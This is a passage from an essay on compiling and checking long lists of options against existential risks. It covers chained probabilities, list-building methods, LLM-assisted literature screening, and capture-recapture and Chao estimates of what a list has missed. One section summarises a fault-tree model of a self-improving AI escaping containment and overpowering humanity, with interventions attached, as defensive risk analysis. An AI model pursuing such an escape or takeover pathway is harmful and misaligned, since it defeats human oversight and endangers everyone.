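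Long chains are easy to oversell because no single step looks hopeless. An advocate who mentioned only steps 1 and 6 would claim a 14% reduction, which is 33 times too high. Small overestimates also compound. If the true chance of every step were a fifth lower, the result would be only about a quarter as large.

Step 2 is easy to leave out. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem* argues that outside experts achieve little if nobody in government can use their work. A funder might therefore do more good by paying for a few trained officials than by paying for another report.

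Trying several measures at once can recover much of the probability lost over a long chain of steps. Suppose the minister who takes up the assessment starts ten measures instead of one, including a grain reserve, a trade agreement and a trial of seaweed farming. If each has the same chances from step 3 onwards, each has a 1.2% chance of success, and there is an 11% chance that at least one succeeds. Multiplying by the 35% chance of getting past step 2 gives an overall chance of 4%, almost ten times the original figure.

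More measures would raise the total, but never above 35%, because they all depend on the same assessment and minister. A second country with its own assessment would raise this ceiling to 58% if the two were independent. Shared budgets would make the real gain smaller, but the assessment might also lead to better plans for pandemics or power failures, which the calculation leaves out.

### Can anyone tell whether it worked?

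Critics object that claims about indirect options are unfalsifiable, because supporters can take the credit if no catastrophe happens and say that governments did too little if one does. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, listed several such options but admitted that it had no strong understanding of how more money would reduce the risks. The Global Priorities Project advised campaigners to expect international efforts to stall several times before they succeed. This is a fair description of diplomacy, but campaigners could also use it to excuse any campaign that was failing.

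The best reply is that people can measure the intermediate steps. In the example above, publishing an assessment that identifies the threat raises the estimated chance of success from 0.42% to 0.6%. Adopting a plan raises it to 3%, and keeping the plan funded and rehearsed raises it to 10%. If no minister has shown any interest after five years, the estimate should fall close to zero.

Some programmes have produced measurable results. The Global Priorities Project cites an exercise that simulated a smallpox outbreak and showed how badly prepared the United States was. Partly as a result, in 2002 the government bought enough vaccine for every American. The doses can be counted, even though nobody knows whether the vaccine will ever prevent a catastrophe. Trials of resilient food could similarly measure how many tonnes a new seaweed farm produces in its first six months.

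Intermediate measures can mislead if they are too easy to meet. A government could publish an assessment every year without storing any food or changing any law. Each entry on a long list should therefore name a result that would be hard to achieve without real progress, and a deadline for achieving it.

The last steps from an indirect option to a lower existential risk remain a matter of judgement. This is also true of direct options, since NASA can measure how far it moved an asteroid but not how much that reduced the risk of extinction. The effect of a risk assessment is harder to predict, though, because it depends on what future politicians do, while physics can predict the path of a deflected asteroid.

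## How long lists are compiled

The last five sections draw on lists compiled by different methods, and each method tends to miss different options. The MIT team extracted its 831 AI mitigations from documents, for example, while the Global Priorities Project got 107 proposals by asking people for ideas. Five methods are common enough to compare: solution scanning, extraction from documents, workshops, a single author's list, and derivation from a causal model.

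### Solution scanning

Solution scanning means listing all the known options for a problem before weighing the evidence for any of them. The conservation biologist William Sutherland and his colleagues argued for it in *Solution scanning as a key policy tool* (2014). They looked for ways to protect regulating ecosystem services, the ways nature keeps conditions stable, such as purifying water, pollinating crops and limiting floods. In their view, managers are unlikely to choose well without a comprehensive, independently checked list of options.

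The team divided the subject into nine services. For each, one expert drafted a list, the rest of the group added to it, and people outside the group commented. Correcting a draft is easier than starting from a blank page. Outside comments help because people who work together may overlook the same things.

The final list has 296 interventions, spread very unevenly across categories. The number in each category varied with how easily people can alter the natural process and how much research there had been on it. A short list can therefore mean that little is possible or that few people have looked, and the count doesn't show which. Similarly, among existential risks, the small number of options against supervolcanoes could reflect the physics of eruptions or how few people work on the problem.

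Sutherland and his colleagues left reviewing the evidence until later. If they had included only options backed by good studies, the list would have contained little beyond what researchers had already chosen to test. Reviewing the evidence for 296 interventions would also have taken far longer than listing them. Both reasons apply even more strongly to existential risks, since nobody can run a trial to test whether an intervention prevents extinction. However, readers may take a listed option as a recommendation, so a compiler has to say clearly that it isn't one.

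The team also compared its results with a literature review and found that the review lacked some of the options, probably because land managers use many methods that nobody has written up in a journal. Experts can also forget options that are in print, so consultation and literature review work best together.

The same approach produced a much longer list during the COVID-19 pandemic. *A solution scan of societal options to reduce transmission and spread* (2021) lists 519 measures that governments and businesses could consider. The team read the literature, consulted specialists in psychology, public health and medicine, asked for ideas on social media, and collected comments on a draft. The first public version, released in May 2020, had 275 measures.

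That growth suggests that even long first drafts by experts can leave out many options. But the first version didn't necessarily lack half of the important ones, since many additions to such a list are small variations on existing entries. The scan also covered only ways to slow the spread of a respiratory virus, so a compiler interested in engineered pandemics would have to look elsewhere for DNA screening or the Biological Weapons Convention.

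### Extraction from documents

The easiest way to start a list is to copy options from existing writing. The policy researcher Rumtin Sepasspour released a public database compiled this way on existential and global catastrophic risk. At release, it had 338 articles and reports published since 2016, and 257 policy ideas.

Sepasspour had collected fewer than one idea per publication, whereas the MIT team, which chose documents with structured lists, found about 64 mitigations in each. Research on existential risk is more often about hazards than remedies, so a compiler has to read a lot of it to find each remedy. Sepasspour was still adding ideas, so the ratio may have risen.

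Publishing the database let readers report mistakes within days. One noticed that some entries listed a paper's authors in the wrong order, a fault that had led this reader to mistake familiar papers for new ones in an older bibliography. Turchin pointed out that at least four of his own papers were missing, including ones on islands and submarines as refuges and on storing humanity's records on the Moon. Some of these subjects are unusual, and if a compiler misses the only paper on an option, the database omits that option too.

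A second database covers policies that might reduce catastrophic risk from AI, mainly ones that the United States could adopt within five to ten years. Abi Olvera compiled it with Rethink Priorities between mid-2022 and early 2023, starting with 443 ideas. She included most of the ideas she found because they came from people working on AI governance, but left out highly experimental ones that read more like imagined scenarios.

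Many of the ideas came from private documents that their authors had never meant to publish. Olvera asked the authors for permission, and some then told her about other lists. Her two largest sources were a survey of people in the field by Rethink Priorities and an exchange of ideas with Sepasspour's group. The exchange created some duplicates, which she kept because their wording or sources differed, so the number of separate ideas is somewhat below 443. The two databases are also not independent, so finding the same idea in both is weak evidence that two people thought of it separately.

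Olvera made most of the decisions about inclusion and ratings alone, and nobody reviewed them. This kept the project quick and the choices fairly consistent, but it also carried her blind spots into the database. Ideas received ratings from "very low" to "very high" for impact, feasibility, specificity and confidence in the impact rating. These ratings usually came from the idea's author, Sepasspour's group or Olvera, and some were her guesses at what the author would have said. The database had no column for possible harm, although she warned that some ideas might have a negative effect.

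Only approved users, mostly people at organisations that work on existential risk from AI, could see the whole database. A smaller group, Rethink Priorities staff and fewer than ten others, could see ideas that contributors had marked as private. Olvera's reasons for restricting access included contributors' privacy, information that could be dangerous, and the chance that readers would misunderstand an idea or act on one that most specialists opposed.

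A reader who asked why the database wasn't public was told that many of the ideas would never have been shared if it were. That is a fair defence, because restricted access still let more people see the ideas than before. But restricting access also prevented the kind of checking that Sepasspour's database received. The public could see only ideas that came from public reports and had scored well, which makes the public version a short list. A better compromise would be to publish every idea whose source is public, whatever its rating, and restrict only the rest.

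### Workshops

A workshop can produce options that nobody has written down. The Global Priorities Project consulted more than 50 researchers and policymakers for its 2017 survey, and gave participants several ways to classify options to help them think. One divided options into prevention, response, endurance and recovery, where endurance means surviving until conditions improve. Another separated options that help with one risk from those that help with several.

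Categories like these prompt people to think about neglected stages of a disaster. They may be why the list included a catalogue of the knowledge survivors would need to rebuild. Towards the end of the sessions, some ideas overlapped with earlier ones. This can mean that a group is running out of ideas, though another group might still have had new ones.

It is hard to tell where any particular proposal came from, because neither the summary nor the appendix on methods gives the origins of individual proposals. The summary refers to three workshops, held in Oxford and at the Finnish foreign ministry in Helsinki, while the appendix lists two sessions and the team's own brainstorming as the main sources. A note-taker could have recorded each proposal's origin with almost no effort.

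The selection was also less harsh than the fall from 107 proposals to three suggests. Four of the seventeen proposals that survived the first cut became parts of a single recommendation, to build international attention to existential risk. These were a training course for diplomats, giving weight to future generations in cost-benefit analysis, lobbying the United Nations, and a UN centre for existential risk. Another began as a treaty on decisive action if climate change became extreme, and ended as a recommendation to develop rules for research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight.

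The report has a box of eight options that reached the later stages but not the final three, and the appendix gives the reasons. For example:

- **Agreements on emergency stockpiles:** these would be hard to distribute fairly in a global catastrophe, and large stockpiles might not be cost-effective.
- **A catalogue of knowledge for recovery:** this would work better as a separate project, and some similar work existed.
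- **A forecasting body:** a general organisation for existential risk might be better, because it could decide for itself how much to spend on forecasting.
- **Support for responsible whistleblowers:** this would be difficult to do responsibly in a way that built on the existing system.

The Project said it hadn't analysed any of the eight ideas enough to decide whether it was good. The box is useful to later compilers because they can check whether each reason still applies. Support for whistleblowers, for example, looks better now than it did in 2017. MIRI's 2025 catalogue of measures for halting dangerous AI includes it, and California passed a law that year to protect employees of AI companies who report serious dangers.

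### A single author's list

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) ends with an appendix of policy and research recommendations. The appendix has 50 entries, some of which contain several proposals. The table compares the number of entries for each hazard with Ord's estimate of the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe within a century.

| Hazard | Entries | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 4 | 1 in 10 |
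| Engineered pandemics | 6 | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 7 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 8 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 4 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosions | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| General | 12 | None |

The list has as many entries for AI as for asteroids, although Ord thought AI 100,000 times more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. As in the MIT collection, the count partly reflects how finely the author divided each subject. One AI entry covers an entire field, technical research on aligning advanced AI with human values, while one climate entry is a better understanding of how clouds affect warming.

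More than half of the entries propose research, better models or better estimates instead of action against a hazard. This emphasis is reasonable for supervolcanoes and stellar explosions, where little else is possible yet. It also reflects the author's background, since scholars tend to notice unanswered questions, and a former diplomat or engineer would probably have written a different list.

A single author has the advantage of considering every hazard under the same definition of existential risk. Ord also discusses many of the proposals in the book, so readers can look up his reasoning. He worded some of them to account for an objection. For example, he suggested research on deflecting asteroids wider than 1 km, but perhaps only with methods that nobody could use as a weapon.

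Ord's list shares several proposals with the Global Priorities Project's survey, including exercises for engineered pandemics, representation for future generations, and making it an international crime to recklessly expose humanity to a risk of extinction. The Project had thanked Ord for his comments on its report, so a compiler who merges the two lists should not treat their agreement as independent support.

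### Options from a causal model

A compiler can also find options by drawing a diagram of how a catastrophe would happen and looking for ways to interrupt each step. Unlike the other four methods, this doesn't depend on someone already having thought of the option. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) contains such a diagram for an AI system that repeatedly improves itself until it can overpower humanity.

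Barrett and Baum used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers also use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The catastrophe is at the top, and each layer below shows what would have to happen to cause the layer above. An AND gate means that all the events beneath it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. They then added boxes for interventions, with arrows to the events that each might affect.

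The catastrophe requires all six conditions in the upper part of the tree, so preventing any one of them would be enough to avert it. The model also contains five interventions attached to the tree.

| Condition | Intervention |
|---|---|
| AI can become superintelligent by improving itself | None |
| People build the first self-improving system | Boards that review risky research |
| Containment fails | Review boards, enhancing human abilities, confinement, and using other AI systems as enforcers |
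| Attempts to give the system safe goals fail | Encouraging safety research |
| The system doesn't make its own goals safe | None |
| Nothing deters the system from acting on unsafe goals | None |

Barrett and Baum wrote that "each model component suggests opportunities to reduce this risk", but they drew their five interventions heavily from Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey and then attached them to their fault tree. The paper is therefore weak evidence that fault trees produce new ideas, and better evidence that they can be used to find gaps in a list.

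Three of the six conditions have no intervention. The first is a fact about what is possible, so nobody can change it. The fifth depends on what a superintelligent system would choose to do by itself. The sixth is more useful to a compiler, who can use it to consider how people might deter such a system, even if they can't. Barrett and Baum cite Bostrom's argument that a system powerful enough to overcome humanity would be impossible to deter.

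The tree has a more promising gap further down, under "containment fails". It shows three ways a system could improve too fast for people to intervene, and no arrows lead to any of them. One is that a great deal of computing hardware is already available for the system to use. Limiting the stock of advanced chips would be an obvious way to make this less likely, and "Restrict hardware" was an entry in the survey from which Barrett and Baum took their options. They said their selection was only illustrative, so the omission isn't a mistake, but anyone checking the tree branch by branch could have found it.

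The gates also affect how much an option reduces the risk. Barrett and Baum couldn't tell whether safe goals would require measures both before and during the system's self-improvement, or if one set would be enough. If each set has an independent 30% chance of failing and either is enough, the chance of failure is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and the second set is a valuable backup. If both are necessary, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, and a compiler who lists measures for only one stage has omitted necessary ones.

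A fault tree only helps identify interventions against the scenarios it includes. Barrett and Baum's tree covers an AI system that seizes control, so it isn't useful for finding ways to stop a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen. They acknowledged gaps in the tree by adding several boxes labelled "other" for causes they hadn't identified, but these boxes don't point to any remedies.

### Comparing the five methods

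The ratings below are judgements drawn from one or two cases each, so they are a rough guide.

| Method | Cost | New ideas | Traceability | Typical omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution scanning | High, since many specialists take part | Some, mostly unpublished practices | Fair, if the team logs each addition | Options nobody has tried |
| Extraction from documents | Low for each option in structured lists, higher elsewhere | Few | High for public documents | Unpublished ideas and work in other languages |
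| Workshop | Moderate | Many | Low, unless someone takes notes | Technical options outside the participants' fields |
| Single author | Low, if the author already knows the field | Depends on the author | High for the reasoning, low for the search | Actions unfamiliar to the author's profession |
| Causal model | High at first, low when reused | Potentially many | High, since each option has a place in the model | Other scenarios, and options with diffuse effects |

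Extraction is usually the best first step because it stops people from spending a workshop rediscovering published options. It is not enough on its own, because all the documents may come from authors who read each other's work, and a new option can take years to appear in them.

A small team could first extract options from documents and place them on a causal diagram. It could then hold a workshop on the parts of the diagram with few entries and publish the draft for comment, as the team behind the virus scan did. For a supervolcano, the diagram might run from eruption to lost sunlight, failed harvests, closed borders and famine. The documents would probably include plenty of food technologies, so the workshop could focus on ways to keep borders open.

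The disadvantage of this order is that people who see a list before thinking for themselves tend to produce variations on it. The team can avoid this by asking participants to write down their own ideas before showing them the diagram. This also produces independent lists, which the team can use to estimate how many options everyone has missed.

### Searching with machines

Extraction takes more work as the literature grows. The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), a bibliography run by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, was an early attempt to automate part of the work. Volunteers read abstracts from a keyword search and marked the relevant ones. A machine-learning model then looked for similar publications in new search results each month. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2020) reported in *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning*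 that volunteers screened 10,001 abstracts in the first ten months. At one minute each, that would take one person about four working weeks.

According to CSER, a publication had to concern a risk that could kill roughly 10 million people, cause human extinction or make civilisation collapse to count as relevant. It didn't need to contain the phrase "existential risk". This helps in finding remedies, because a specialist in seaweed farming or sewage testing may never use the term.

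Recall is the share of relevant publications that a search finds. CSER's *Key concepts* describes three versions of the TERRA model, with recall targets of 50%, 75% and 95%. These targets count only publications that volunteers would have judged relevant. The model assesses only papers that match the keywords, so if the keywords find 80% of the relevant literature and the model identifies 95% of that, the overall recall is 76%.

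Higher recall also means more reading. Suppose 300 of 10,000 abstracts are relevant. The 50% version might pick out 200 abstracts, of which 150 are relevant, while the 95% version picks out 1,500, of which 285 are relevant. Finding the extra 135 papers would mean reading another 1,300 abstracts, which would take about 22 hours at a minute each. That is worth doing when compiling a long list, because missing an option is much worse than spending a minute on an irrelevant abstract.

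Shackelford and colleagues warned that several problems had to be solved before anyone could use these methods in a systematic review, which is meant to find all the relevant evidence. Language models have since improved the results considerably, at least in medicine. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested the otto-SR system against human reviewers. It found 96.7% of the relevant studies and rejected 97.9% of the irrelevant ones, while the human reviewers found 81.7% and rejected 98.1%.

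With the same 10,000 abstracts, the system would find 290 of the 300 relevant papers and wrongly include about 200 others. The people would find 245 and wrongly include about 180. The system's advantage is that it misses fewer relevant papers, which is what someone compiling a list of options needs most. But the team was testing a system it had built, and medical reviews have unusually clear criteria, such as which patients and treatments to include. Accuracy would probably be lower in a search for ways to reduce existential risk, because that criterion is much vaguer.

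Finding a paper is also easier than extracting the options from it. In the same test, otto-SR extracted data correctly 93.1% of the time, compared with 79.7% for people. The MIT team got worse results in the same year, when its language models invented, merged or left out mitigations. The tasks are quite different, since a clinical trial usually reports the number of patients in a table, whereas a proposal for a new treaty may be spread over three paragraphs of argument.

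A simple safeguard against invented options is to make the model quote the passage behind each one, so that ordinary software can check whether the passage is in the document. This doesn't catch options the model missed. To estimate how many it misses, a compiler can give it some documents that people have searched by hand. If the people found 100 options and the model found 85 of them, it will probably miss at least 15% in similar documents, and more if the people missed some too.

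### What each entry should record

An entry with six fields is enough for someone else to check an option, compare it with others and correct it. The entry for one of Ord's proposals, to take American missiles off hair-trigger alert, could look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | The president of the United States |
| Action | Stop keeping land-based missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack |
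| Risk | A nuclear war that begins with a false alarm |
| Causal step | The president has time to find out that the alarm is false |
| Source | Ord, *The Precipice*, appendix |
| Date | Proposed in 2020 |

Filling in the first two fields reveals which entries aren't yet interventions. Ord's list includes "develop our thinking about grand strategy for humanity", which has no actor and no particular action. It also reveals which entries should be split. His proposal for the Biological Weapons Convention combines a larger budget, more staff and a power to investigate suspected breaches. Member states could agree to the budget and staff but refuse the investigative power, so each of the three needs its own entry.

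Two entries with different wording are the same option if their actor, action, risk and causal step all match. A compiler can then merge them and keep both sources. If only the action matches, linking the entries may be better. For example, a grain reserve could appear under both nuclear war and supervolcanoes, and readers could see from the link that one purchase helps with both.

The source listed for an idea should be the place where the compiler found it. When Olvera found an idea in a private document and a very similar one in a public report, she listed the public report so that users could cite it. This makes the database look as if it relied more on published work than it did. Recording both sources, with the private one visible only to the compiler if necessary, would avoid this.

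The date of a proposal matters because later events can change its status. Ord recommended renewing New START before it expired in February 2021. The United States and Russia renewed it that month for five years, but it has now expired. He also wanted the United States to rejoin the Paris climate agreement, which it did in 2021 before leaving again. Someone who copied either proposal without its date couldn't tell whether it was still open, already achieved or newly relevant.

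Olvera's database suggests a seventh field, for how an option could do harm. At five minutes an entry, filling in seven fields for 443 ideas would take about 37 hours, which is little compared with the months she spent gathering them. Ratings are better kept separate from these fields, because compilers can define them differently. Olvera used "confidence" to mean how sure she was of an impact rating, while Sepasspour's group mostly defined it as how sure they were that an idea was good. A clearly useless idea would therefore score high under her definition and low under theirs, so combining the two columns would give a meaningless number.

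## How to estimate what a list has missed

A compiler who has recorded where each option came from can estimate how many are still missing. Coverage is the share of all options that a long list contains. Nobody can measure it directly, because nobody knows the total, but repeated suggestions provide some evidence. Many options are probably missing if most of those on the list came from only one adviser each, and few if nearly all came up several times.

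### Coverage and mention probability

Mention probability, *p*, is the chance that one adviser, when asked, names a given option. The chance that the adviser leaves it out is 1 − *p*. If *n* advisers answer independently, they all leave it out with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the option gets onto the list with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Expected coverage is the average of this over all the options:

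expected coverage = average of [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Averaging the mention probabilities before applying the formula would be a mistake, because different sets of probabilities can have the same mean. Suppose there are 100 options and each adviser names 20 on average. The mean mention probability is 0.2 whether every option has a probability of 0.2, or half have 0.38 and the other half 0.02.

| Advisers | Coverage, all at 0.2 | Coverage, half at 0.38 and half at 0.02 | Share of the obscure half found |
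|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 67% | 50% | 10% |
| 20 | 99% | 67% | 33% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 93% | 87% |

Twenty advisers make about 400 suggestions in either case. In the second case, only about 20 of these concern the obscure half, and nearly all the others repeat options the compiler already has. Finding 90% of the obscure half would take about 114 advisers. Finding someone who knows the obscure options well is much more efficient, since one adviser with a 50% chance of naming each such option would find about as many as 34 advisers with a 2% chance each.

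The formula also assumes that advisers answer independently. If twenty advisers consisted of five groups of four, and everyone in a group had read the same handbook and gave the same answers, together they would find no more than five independent advisers would. In the first case, coverage would fall from 99% to 67%.

### Saturation

Researchers who interview people often stop when further interviews produce almost nothing new, a point they call saturation. In the second case above, a twenty-first adviser would name about 20 options, and on average fewer than one of them would be new. The compiler would probably conclude that the list was complete, even though a third of the options were missing.

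Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) studied saturation in 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria. The first twelve interviews in Ghana produced 92% of the codes, or labels for distinct ideas, that the team had created after all thirty interviews there. This is useful for planning similar interviews, but the 92% is a share of the ideas found in thirty interviews, not of everything that women in Ghana might have said.

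In *The Voice of the Customer*, Griffin and Hauser (1991) also estimated what their interviews had missed. They interviewed 30 potential buyers of picnic baskets, coolers and similar products, and found 220 distinct needs. Of these, 38 were mentioned by only one person each, 43 by two people, and the most common one by 24. Twenty interviews were enough to find more than 90% of the 220.

Griffin and Hauser then fitted a curve to the mention probabilities, which averaged about 0.16. The curve implied that the 30 customers had named 89.8% of all needs, leaving about 25 unnamed. If every need had a probability of 0.16, 30 interviews would have found 99.5% of them. The curve also implied that the first 20 interviews had found about 84% of all needs, so if the researchers had relied on saturation and stopped there, they would have overestimated how complete their list was. But nobody could check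 the estimated total, which depends on the shape of the curve for rarely mentioned needs.

A focus group may count as fewer advisers than it has members. In a study of office equipment from the same work, a two-hour focus group found 50% of the known needs on average, while two one-hour interviews found 51%. A compiler who relies on a single reader may also miss many options that are already in the notes. Seven analysts, some of them teams, read the transcripts of the picnic-basket interviews, and each found only 45% to 68% of the needs. The professional expert in such research was near the bottom of that range.

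### Estimates from overlap

Two lists are enough for a rough estimate of the total. Suppose one team lists 100 options and another independently lists 80, with 40 on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's options, so it probably found about 40% of all options. Since 80 is 40% of 200, the estimated total is 200. In general,

estimated total = length of first list × length of second list ÷ number on both

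The capture-recapture method can be used to estimate how many items a list has missed. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next catch. *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation* (Kornish and Ulrich, 2011) notes that Laplace reportedly used such a method to estimate the population of France in 1802.

Shared sources make a list look more complete than it is. In the example, the combined list has 140 options, or 70% of the estimated total. Suppose the second team had taken 20 of its entries from the first team's list instead of finding 20 others. The overlap would rise to 60, the estimated total would fall to 133, and the combined list would shrink to 120 options. The list would then appear to be 90% complete, but if there are really 200 options, it would cover only 60% of them.

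Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, studied this problem in estimates of the number of drug users. Clinics, police and probation services keep overlapping lists, partly because they refer people to one another. A person who reaches a second list by referral is "precaptured", and the resulting overlap doesn't help estimate how many people are on neither list. Jones and colleagues simulated a population of 200,000 in which two services referred some of their clients to a third. The three lists contained 113,405 people. A model that assumed the lists were independent estimated the total at 154,400. Its 95% confidence interval was only 153,700 to 155,100, because it allowed for chance but not for the mistaken assumption.

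Olvera's exchange of AI policy ideas with Sepasspour's group was a referral in this sense, so their databases would probably overlap even if both had missed thousands of other ideas.

Overlap can also be misleading when advisers have had no contact. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* notes that unequal chances of inclusion are enough to make lists resemble each other. In the earlier example, where half the options are obscure, two independent advisers would each name about 20 options and have about seven in common. The formula would give a total of about 55, when there are 100.

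If people avoid repeating each other, capture-recapture overestimates the total instead. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes both errors and recommends using at least three sources, since independence can't be checked with only two. In solution scanning, experts add to a draft list that someone else has written. They have no reason to name an option already on it, so the overlap is close to zero and the estimated total is far too large. Capture-recapture works only if the experts write down their own ideas before they see the draft.

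Having more sources does not always make it clear how many cases a list has missed. Jones and colleagues also used real records of 192,551 drug users in England from three sources. Four models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Only knowledge of how the services worked could help in choosing between the models.

### Chao's lower bound

When there are many advisers, a compiler can use the number of options that were named once and the number named twice. The statistician Anne Chao published a formula for this in 1987, which ecologists later adopted for counting species:

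options missing ≥ (number named once)² ÷ (2 × number named twice)

Suppose a list has 120 options, of which 60 were each named by only one adviser and 20 by exactly two. At least 60² ÷ (2 × 20) = 90 options are missing, so there are at least 210 in total, and the list covers at most 57% of them. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) gives the full formula, which multiplies the missing number by (*n* − 1)/*n* for *n* advisers. With ten advisers, at least 81 options are missing and the total is at least 201. The correction is small when there are many advisers.

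The reasoning is as follows:

1. If all options had the same mention probability, the full formula would give exactly the expected number missing.
2. If some options are harder to think of than others, the expected number missing is larger than the formula gives. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products.
3. Mention probabilities always vary in practice, so the result is a lower bound.

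In the example where half the options are obscure, the bound depends heavily on the number of advisers. With the counts that five advisers would produce on average, the formula gives a total of at least 58. With twenty advisers, it gives at least 97, close to the true 100, because a few of the obscure options have by then come up once or twice and so affect the counts.

For Griffin and Hauser's interviews, the formula gives a total of at least 236 needs, consistent with the 245 implied by their curve. The bound requires no assumption about the curve's shape. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Improved nonparametric lower bound of species richness*, argue that when many species are almost undetectable, an accurate lower bound is better than an inaccurate estimate of the total. This also applies to lists of options, since a compiler mainly needs to know whether it is safe to stop.

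### When two options are the same

All these methods depend on deciding which suggestions count as the same option. In the example that gave a total of 210, suppose 20 of the 60 options named once were really ten options, each worded in two ways. After merging them, the list has 110 options, 40 named once and 30 named twice, and the bound falls to 137. Failing to merge duplicates can therefore push a "lower bound" above the true total. Shared sources usually make the bound too low.

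Kornish and Ulrich's study shows how large an effect these decisions can have. They collected 1,368 ideas for new products and businesses from five groups of students, most of whom contributed about five ideas each. Another 230 students then read overlapping samples of the ideas and grouped those that were similar or identical. Kornish and Ulrich's estimates of the total number of distinct ideas that people like those in the five groups could have produced ranged from 1,103 for classroom technologies to 2,735 for web-based products.

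One of the groups, 47 executives studying for a business degree, produced 232 ideas for new ventures. The share of possible ideas that they covered depended mainly on the rule for deciding whether two ideas were the same.

| Rule for counting two ideas as one | Distinct ideas found | Estimated total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 70% of raters called them identical | 220 | 2,165 | 10% |
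| At least 50% of raters called them identical | 191 | About 580 | 33% |
| They meet the same specific need | 110 | 158 | 70% |
| They belong to the same general category | 69 | 82 | 84% |

The total in the second row comes from applying Kornish and Ulrich's formula to their count. Even under the first rule, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1,205 to 3,704.

A claim about coverage is meaningless without a rule for when two entries count as the same. The list of ways to deflect an asteroid is nearly complete if an entry means a physical mechanism, but far from complete if it means a particular spacecraft design. Treating entries as the same only when they share an actor, action, risk and causal step gives a more detailed list, with lower coverage, than treating them as the same whenever they share an action. A compiler could report coverage under both rules, using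 the looser one to show whether a whole kind of action may be missing and the stricter one to show how much detail remains to be found.

High coverage also doesn't mean that the best options are on the list. Kornish and Ulrich tested whether unusual ideas were more valuable and found no evidence that they were. Where they found a relationship, people slightly preferred ideas that resembled many others. That is mildly reassuring about the options a list misses, but the ratings measured appeal to other students, which may have little to do with value in preventing a catastrophe. Griffin and Hauser warn that few customers mention the "exciting" needs that can make a product succeed, often because most people don't think anyone could meet those needs. Some options for reducing existential risks may likewise go unmentioned because most people don't think they are possible.

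### A stopping rule for literature searches

Researchers conducting a systematic review need to know when to stop searching. Medical researchers have used overlap to check literature searches since at least the 1990s. *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) describes the method.

In *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule*, Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009) tested the idea on a finished review of tools for managing osteoporosis. Searches of four databases had found 1,246 potentially relevant articles, out of 1,838 estimated by the model. Among articles that passed to full-text review, the searches had found 42 of an estimated 49. Kastner and colleagues concluded that the method could show how close a search was to completion, but wanted more studies of its usefulness for deciding when to stop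 searching.

A later test showed that the estimated total can rise as a search continues. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* (Stelfox, Foster and colleagues, 2013) examined a search for ways to measure the quality of trauma care. Two databases supplied 174 articles for full reading, from which the model estimated a total of 186, with a confidence interval of 180 to 194. A third database brought the number found to 186 but raised the estimated total to 236, so estimated coverage fell from 94% to 79%. Stelfox and colleagues suggested that reviewers might stop after finding 80% of the estimated total. Under that rule, they would have stopped before the third database, with 74% of the later estimate.

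Estimates also vary with the choice of model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes how Rücker and colleagues compared a model chosen by hand with one chosen by an algorithm. The two models estimated 82 and 127 missing articles for a review on gastroenterology, and 140 and 188 for one on blood disorders.

Most of these tests show how the estimates behave but not whether they are right, because nobody knew the true total. Simulations can compare an estimate with a known total. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) simulated reviews in which software chose documents for people to read, and concluded that stopping rules based on versions of Chao's formula worked well. One rule stopped the review when the best estimate showed that the search had reached its target, and a more cautious rule waited until the 95% confidence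 interval showed this.

Other stopping rules have had mixed results. According to *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, a rule by Yu and Menzies that aimed to find 95% of relevant documents typically fell short in two of four collections. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* recommends that reviewers who stop early report how confident they are that they reached a stated target. Compilers of options could do the same, but they should expect more uncertainty because proposals are much harder to match than articles.

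### Options that nobody has thought of

The methods assume a fixed set of options. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities* gives a simple example of how changes in the set distort the result. When children move in or out of an area between two counts, fewer appear in both, and the estimate is too high. The same would happen if a compiler compared a list of AI options from 2014 with one from 2025, because much of the difference would reflect new ideas and changed circumstances rather than options the earlier list had missed.

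The study of homeless adolescents also includes a warning that estimates based on small overlaps are unreliable. If two advisers name 20 options each and have four in common, the estimated total is 100. One more match would lower it to 80, and one fewer would raise it to 133. A compiler therefore needs many advisers or long lists to get a useful estimate.

An option that nobody has thought of has a mention probability of zero, so the coverage formula gives zero for it however many advisers take part. Such an option also doesn't affect the number of options named once or twice. Kornish and Ulrich note that schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons would each suggest a different range of ideas for surgical instruments, so an estimate applies only to ideas that people like those consulted could have produced.

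For example, measuring the overlap between experts' ideas in 2014 might have shown that Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey lacked some ideas already in circulation, but not how many new ideas people would have once they had working systems to study. Causal diagrams are more useful for finding ideas no one has had yet, since a step with no remedy attached can prompt someone to invent one.

### Applying the methods to existential risk

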